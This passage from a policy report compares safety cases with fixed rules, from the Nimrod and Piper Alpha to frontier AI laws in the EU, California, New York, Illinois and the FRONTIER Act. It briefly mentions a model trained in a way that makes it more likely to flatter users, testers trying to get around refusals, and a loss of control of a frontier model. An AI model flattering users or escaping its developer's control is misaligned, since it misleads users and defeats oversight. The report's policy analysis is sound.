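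Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases", rather than returning to rules. He wanted them to be an aid to thinking. In December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech given 25 years after the Piper Alpha disaster, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned that compliance with long regulations gives false comfort and draws attention to the process instead of the problem.

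### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, and regulations in 1992 required offshore operators to write them. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

The record since then looks good. Reported leaks of oil and gas have fallen since the 1990s, and no installation in British waters has had another disaster on that scale. But such disasters are so rare that their absence proves little. Suppose that, without safety cases, one would happen every 25 years on average:

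```
Chance of no disaster in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026

if safety cases changed nothing (one in 25 years)     e^(-33/25)  =  27%
if safety cases halved the rate (one in 50 years)     e^(-33/50)  =  52%
```

If safety cases halved the risk, a period this long without a disaster would be only about twice as likely as if they had no effect. The rate of one disaster in 25 years is an assumption, since one disaster is not enough to estimate it.

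Leaks are common enough to count, but much else changed at the same time. A separate regulation required operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on their pipelines, so a fixed requirement may explain some of the improvement. The government also moved inspection from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators replaced old equipment, and some fields closed. All operators came under the new regime at about the same time, so researchers have no group of British platforms without safety cases for comparison.

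Other industries offer no better test. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and the literature contained little systematic measurement. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, and that the useful question is whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere.

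They also doubt that simply comparing accident rates would settle much. Researchers would first need to watch how engineers write and use safety cases, and work out how the writing is supposed to change what they build. Writing a safety case may help engineers understand their own system better. If so, software that writes it for them would save labour but remove that benefit. AI developers should take this possibility seriously because they can have a model draft the whole document.

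### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to asking people to show that a system is safe, because they tend to look for evidence that it is and usually find some. Her best-known statement of this criticism is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), which had circulated since 2011. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the problems she identifies, beginning with confirmation bias, resemble those that Haddon-Cave found. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the possible result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

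Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to the regulator, who comes to think like the company instead of acting as its adversary. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why, if the bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the people who certify civil aircraft, who also assess evidence from manufacturers but under a different regime. A post in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), reports that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both regimes, and that assessors approach it the same way under each.

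These are the impressions of experienced people rather than measurements. At most, they suggest that fixed requirements do not remove the bias either. Somebody who ticks off a list of tests can also want the system to pass, but a safety case gives that wish more influence because its writer chooses which claims to make and which evidence to cite. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, concludes from earlier research that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this objection credible, though they reject some others for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

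Supporters of safety cases have proposed three remedies. One is to require the writer to record defeaters, the doubts and objections that would undo a claim. This would probably have helped with the Nimrod, because somebody who saw a blank space beside "fire suppression" might have inspected the aircraft. It would have helped less with people who believed the aircraft was safe anyway, since they could have dismissed a defeater in a sentence.

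The second remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the argument. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that a reviewer without the power to reject an argument can still find serious weaknesses in it. QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod shows that a formally independent adviser adds little if it doesn't read the documents. A company or regulator can reduce that risk by asking the reviewer for specific objections, which are much harder to provide than a signature without reading the documents.

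The third option is to have somebody argue that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have proposed reviewing such arguments, called "risk cases", alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a reason to be careful with the term, but it does not show that two opposing arguments work worse than one. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on a frontier model.

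### The dispute over AI safety cases

AI researchers took up safety cases largely because nuclear power, aviation and other industries already used them. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is a good reason only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods, and they find that published sketches of AI safety cases often do not use them.

They also criticise proposals to split the safety case into parts, such as one for pretraining, because decisions in one phase affect the others. They dispute the suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for weak models. They think the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it.

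The paper's example for dangerous biology covers the model's whole life cycle. The company first considers which relevant material is in the training data and accepts that it cannot remove all of that material. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Finally, a named person accepts the remaining risk, including the risk that the training has made the model more likely to flatter its users.

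Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection, close to Leveson's. He argues that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because a team gathering evidence can still favour the evidence it hopes to find.

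Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote that critique, also helped to develop a fuller alternative, the BIG argument. The letters stand for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The case weighs safety against other values such as fairness, connects the technical claims with social and ethical ones, and relies on established safety practice. It can contain four kinds of argument:

| Argument about | What it might cover in the biology example |
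|---|---|
| ethics | whether the people who bear the risk also benefit, and whether refusals obstruct vaccine research |
| the whole system | account checks, monitoring and the software around the model |
| a model for one purpose | a tool built on the model, for instance to screen drug candidates |
| a general-purpose model | the trial with novices and the attempts to get around refusals |

The claim that "the model helps novices make a pathogen" combines a fact about the model with facts about people, laboratories and suppliers. Habli and colleagues stress that a model cannot produce this kind of harm on its own. Separating these facts is useful because a company can then see which of them its trial has measured.

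Advocates' best evidence that a written safety argument can change a design comes from medicine. A team had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs is dangerous if the dose changes suddenly. In 2,160 past treatment decisions, doctors had made such a change 3% of the time, while the model recommended one 35% of the time. The team altered the model's inputs and retrained it with a penalty for sudden dose changes, which cut its rate to 8%. The improvement was substantial, at least on past records, but it came from studying the hazard and retraining the model, and a fixed rule requiring both might have achieved as much.

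The BIG argument is less useful for a model that millions of people use for different purposes. A hospital knows who will use its sepsis tool and for what, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot write a separate argument for every product built on it. For the general-purpose part, Habli and colleagues adapt a proposal from AI safety researchers, but they describe this part of the field as early and not yet independently scrutinised. They admit that industries have adopted safety cases because the idea is plausible, without conclusive evidence, and they call for case studies on real AI systems.

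### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep risk acceptable, while regulators closely supervise how developers apply them and urgently build up their own expertise. They add that regulators should probably replace some of the principles with rules as good practice becomes clearer. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

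Some parts of an instrument can be ready for fixed rules before others. Engineers have encrypted stored data for decades, so a rule about encrypting weights is unlikely to prevent a better practice. Trials of how much a model helps novices are much newer, and companies still disagree about whom to recruit and what task to set. A rule that fixed the task now might entrench a poor one. In a few years, a regulator whose staff had compared 30 such trials could write a much better rule.

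Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because they think a safety case should fit its context and change with it. But they also want industry standards for particular hazards, similar to the integrity levels that carmakers use to decide how rigorously to develop a component. This narrows the disagreement, since both groups could accept a standard for running a biology trial, so long as the company still had to argue what the result meant for its own model.

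The proposal's weak point is timing. A legislature can enact a principle in one vote, but a regulator needs years to hire and train people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. If the principles are enacted and the regulator never builds that expertise, companies will have neither clear rules nor anyone competent to judge their justifications. The Nimrod safety case was in much the same position for several years.

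### Objections to a report that nobody approves

Most safety cases in older industries need approval from whoever receives them. A Model Report under the EU Code goes to the AI Office, which may question it but does not have to approve it. This difference affects how much weight each objection deserves.

A company writing a safety argument is still biased, because it wants to release the model. The ministry's manual cites a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, about the "apologetic safety case". Engineers write this kind of case after the design is final, when a redesign would cost too much, and they typically admit that something does not quite work but explain why that is acceptable. A company that finds a weakness a week before launch has a strong reason to do the same. The Code's requirement to evaluate models during development reduces this danger,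 but only if someone acts on the early results.

Bias in the regulator is less of a concern because the AI Office receives Model Reports without approving them. Officials who had approved a model might hesitate to criticise it later, since they would have to admit a mistake and could damage their own reputation. Companies also cannot truthfully tell customers that the AI Office has approved their Model Reports, so there is no sign-off to mislead people as QinetiQ's did when it made the Nimrod safety case look checked.

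Safety documents are more likely to be neglected when no official has to approve them. An official who must accept or refuse a document has at least a deadline and a reason to read it. A Model Report can go unread until an accident, and the company may come to expect that. The Code requires the company to update the report, which partly answers the complaint that safety cases are ignored once written, but the company itself decides whether most of the events that trigger an update have occurred.

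The common complaint that safety cases take too long to approve hardly applies here, because the company in the example can release its model without waiting for an official to read several hundred pages. The faster release is a benefit, but it means the public may be using models that nobody outside the company has examined as closely as an offshore regulator examines a platform.

### Where both approaches have failed

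Rules have failed in ways that resemble the Nimrod case. Piper Alpha operated under an older regime of detailed regulations and inspections. The disaster began after a breakdown in the platform's work permit system led workers to start a pump whose safety valve had been removed for maintenance. An inspector had visited the platform the month before, and Lord Cullen's inquiry found the inspections superficial.

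US regulators certify airliners largely against detailed technical requirements, a kind of regime that Ladkin cited favourably. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House of Representatives committee criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for leaving too much of the review to Boeing's employees.

In each of these cases, the people responsible for checking either did not look closely or relied on the organisation they were supposed to check. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a similar point among the main criticisms of safety cases, namely that their value depends on the regulatory culture around them. The value of rules seems to depend on that culture too.

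This pattern is limited as evidence because inquiries start from an accident and search for lapses, so they nearly always find some. Equally careless reviews that no accident followed don't get a public inquiry. The cases therefore cannot show how many accidents a better review would prevent, or whether arguments or rules work better when the review is good. They do show that both detailed rulebooks and long safety cases can fail without competent checking.

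They also give some idea of what competent checking involves. *MASSC Issue 3* quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A good reviewer of the Nimrod case would have inspected the aircraft, talked to its mechanics and compared the claimed leak rate with the maintenance records. In the biology example, a good reviewer would read complete sessions from the trial, talk to the people who tried to get around the safeguards, and check the logs to see whether those safeguards were running all year. Checking the logs could have caught an error like the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers.

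## The combinations regulators are adopting

Under all four instruments, the company decides whether to release a model. The instruments differ in how much the company has to explain and who reads the explanation.

| Instrument | Duties | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who reads the result | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | none that bind; mostly tasks and internal records for those who follow it | the organisation | anyone the organisation shows it to | the organisation |
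| ISO/IEC 42001 | tasks; reasons for including or excluding controls; sign-off without reasons | the organisation | an auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate | the organisation |
| California's SB 53 | tasks and disclosure; reasons only for redactions and changes to the framework | the developer | the public and state officials | the developer; the attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards |
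| EU Code | all four kinds | the company, which must justify its choice | the AI Office | the company; the Commission can restrict or recall the model afterwards |

### Three combinations in use

A certified management system, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, combines fixed procedures with criteria that the organisation writes itself. Large developers have obtained certificates, but lawmakers have shown little interest in requiring them. Colorado has repealed the act that accepted the standard, and Europe is drafting its own standard.

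California's combination is a published framework that binds the company that wrote it. This costs the state little because it doesn't need experts to write detailed rules or to read arguments before a release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Legislators elsewhere in the United States have copied California's model more than any other.

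Under the EU's combination, a company files a justification with a regulator and supports it with at least a specified minimum of evidence. This requires more of both the company and the AI Office than the other combinations do, and no other jurisdiction appears to have adopted it.

### Approval of a safety case before release

A fourth combination would keep the company's safety argument but require an official to accept it before the public could use the model. Offshore operators already work under this kind of rule. No jurisdiction appears to have enacted one for frontier models, and even the closest proposals do not go that far.

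China controls releases in advance through fixed tests. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, the company waits for clearance before launching. A technical document from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. The tests deal mainly with prohibited content, and the company does not have to argue that passing them shows the model is safe.

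After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing AI models before release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said future models might be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. But on 12 June, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It could therefore restrict a model without first judging a safety case.

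A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill would require only participation, so a company could apparently still deploy a system that tested badly.

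The workload may be one reason why nobody has gone further. Suppose ten companies each release four frontier models a year, and reviewing each safety case takes four specialists three months. The regulator would need 40 full-time specialists, and every release would wait at least three months. An exemption for models that closely resemble an approved one, like that in the EU Code, would reduce both figures.

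Even so, Ziosi expects many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. But at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to automatically withhold any model that had not passed independent tests, according to 張 (2026) in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

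New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. Later amendments dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's.

New York requires large developers to register with the state and publish a framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a report on each model, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which quotes the statute. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through the state's records law. A first violation can cost $1 million, and each later violation can cost $3 million.

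New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the state counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it probably would not have qualified in New York either.

New York has put more effort into finding people to read what companies submit. Its new oversight office, DIGIT, hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A research centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced systems independently and help the office review frameworks, and the state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

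These reviewers could notice that a company's biology tier starts at a ratio no model can reach. The act does not appear to let them reject a framework because its tiers are too lenient. But a company may prefer changing a tier to defending it to people who understand the trial.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as built on the "same core regulatory template" as the laws of California and New York. The act requires a framework and a report on each new or substantially modified model. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Like New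 York's act, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so the result depends heavily on how the company worded them. An auditor could spot an ambiguous rule, such as one that refers only to "the upper 95% limit", before it caused a public dispute, and would probably have noticed that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's system cards. The auditor would not assess whether the tiers themselves were sensible.

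Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader move from disclosure to independent verification. However, New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation from RAISE, much as California had dropped audits from SB 53. CSIS reports that a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require outside audits but was not close to passing, while a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would only require developers to disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator.

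### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It builds on California's design by adding people who would judge companies' choices. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Large developers would also need an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks.

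The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a stricter check. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their frameworks, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The company in the example, with revenue of about $500 million a year, would reach only $1.5 billion over three years, so nobody would have to assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

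The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. Its position would be firmer than METR's in its October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to recommend a long list of remedies in order to cover whatever goes wrong later.

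The bill has its own definition of acceptable mitigation. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk far enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of both. Earlier, a simple risk model with invented numbers gave 0.0002 additional attacks a year for the release in the example. US agencies value a prevented death at about $13 million when they weigh regulations, and on that basis the expected harm would be:

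```
If an attack kills 1,000 people
    0.0002 × 1,000       =  0.2 deaths a year    =  $2.6 million a year

If an attack kills 10 million people
    0.0002 × 10,000,000  =  2,000 deaths a year  =  $26 billion a year
```

The company's revenue of about $500 million roughly indicates how much customers value its products. By that measure, the benefits are nearly 200 times the harm in the first case, and the harm is about 50 times the benefits in the second. The comparison depends on how bad the worst attack could be, which the trial with novices does not measure. Buhl and colleagues' limit on risk, by contrast, does not depend on the benefits.

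A developer would not need the verifier's approval to release a model. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, use or deployment. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

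"Imminent" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A small chance of a disaster next year may count as a present risk, though a court would have to decide whether the Secretary could rely on that reading. Either way, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous, whereas an operator seeking approval for an offshore safety case has to show that the installation is safe.

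In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially, but an employee who saw a team choose the more favorable of two statistical limits could not use that process, because the choice would not count as an incident.

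The group also criticises the bill's pre-emption clause, which would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

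### Other proposals in Washington

The FRONTIER Act developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same two representatives released in June. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, under the bill, the government could block certain unsafe models and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear whether the bill would require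 a framework, model reports or a written justification. The dispute is over who would run the safety tests.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

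A proposal by Sen. Marsha Blackburn is closer to the state laws. It combines risk protocols, transparency reports and reporting to the Department of Homeland Security with pre-emption of state rules on catastrophic risk.

### South Korea, Britain and the Paris Call

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Companies must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of any system that was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets further criteria. They must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not require them to publish a framework, use outside evaluators or conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced that it would not impose fines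 for at least the first year.

Britain, which did more than most countries to develop safety cases, has no equivalent law for frontier AI. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. No such bill appears to have reached Parliament by December 2026. The AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements and has helped to develop safety cases for AI, but it cannot require developers to produce them.

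Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

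### How far the rules agree

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Framework | Report on each model | Incident reporting | Outside evaluation | Reasoned conclusion that risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force | yes | yes | 15 days | disclose the extent of any | no |
| New York, RAISE | in force from 1 January 2027 | yes | yes | 72 hours | disclose whether used | no |
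| Illinois, SB 315 | in force from 1 January 2027 | yes | yes | 72 hours | annual audit from 2028 | no |
| FRONTIER Act | pending bill | yes | yes | 72 hours | annual audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | from the verifier, not the developer |
| EU Code | voluntary, under a binding act | yes | yes | 2 to 15 days | yes, with exceptions | yes |
| South Korea | in force, with fines on hold | internal system only | results sent to the ministry | monitoring and response only | no | no |
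| Britain | no bill | no | no | no | no | no |
| Paris Call | voluntary | no | no | shared alerts, no deadline | "where appropriate" | no |

CSIS sees an emerging consensus around four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The table supports this for the American laws and the EU, though they differ in what companies must publish. It offers much less support for a worldwide consensus.

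The American rows are also not independent of one another. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which is California's wording. It reuses the thresholds of 10^26 operations, 50 people and $1 billion, the 30-day deadline for justifying a changed framework and the quarterly summaries on internal use. Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) wrote in a Q&A that the June draft would "federalize" the three state laws. When four legislatures use the same text, this shows that it is politically acceptable but doesn't amount to four separate tests of it. If California defined incidents too narrowly, the states that copied its definition have the same gap.

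The FRONTIER Act departs from the template here by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable. Changes like this are better evidence of what legislators have learned than the clauses they kept unchanged.

The resemblance between California and the EU is more informative, since different institutions wrote the two texts under different legal systems. But both drew on existing industry practice. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing. Agreement on frameworks therefore partly reflects what companies were willing to do. Companies had no common practice of outside approval for regulators to copy, and the rules differ on who checks the company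 and whether it must call the risk acceptable.

Companies' compliance documents may make the laws look more alike than they are. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a de facto national standard. A developer could write one framework for California, New York, Illinois and the EU. This would benefit the public, because California requires developers to publish the framework and the EU Code requires them to give reasons for the tiers.

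But companies also have a reason to write two frameworks. Because California's attorney general can enforce a framework, a cautious company might publish a short one there and send the AI Office a fuller one. OpenAI already has two frameworks, and its dispute with the Midas Project is partly about which one it has to follow. A shared template makes compliance easier, but it does not guarantee that the company gives everyone the same argument.

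### California's recognition of federal rules

SB 53 has one provision for avoiding duplicate work. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. The federal rule need not require reports to California. A developer must declare to the office that it intends to rely on the federal rule, and can then meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following it. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

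The provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer could not use a federal framework or model report in place of the ones California requires. A report to the EU AI Office does not count because the rule has to be federal. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline and broader definition of incidents might qualify, but the bill would override California's reporting rules anyway. The provision would be most useful if the federal government adopted reporting duties without pre-empting state law. KPMG notes that it is unclear whether the option to defer to federal rules would protect state laws from a federal challenge.

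### Opposition and delay

The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Earlier that month, he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

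New York and Illinois both completed their laws after the order despite this opposition. But the opposition makes it uncertain how long those laws will last. A federal law could pre-empt them with something like the FRONTIER Act, which is stricter in several respects, or with lighter rules that merely remove them. The White House's March 2026 recommendations favoured the lighter option.

Europe's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those duties depend heavily on technical standards that the standards bodies have not finished, so the delay partly reflects how long detailed requirements take to write. The delay does not apply to Article 55. If an employer uses a recruitment tool built on the model in the example, the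 tool's provider has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but the company that made the model must already assess and mitigate its systemic risks.
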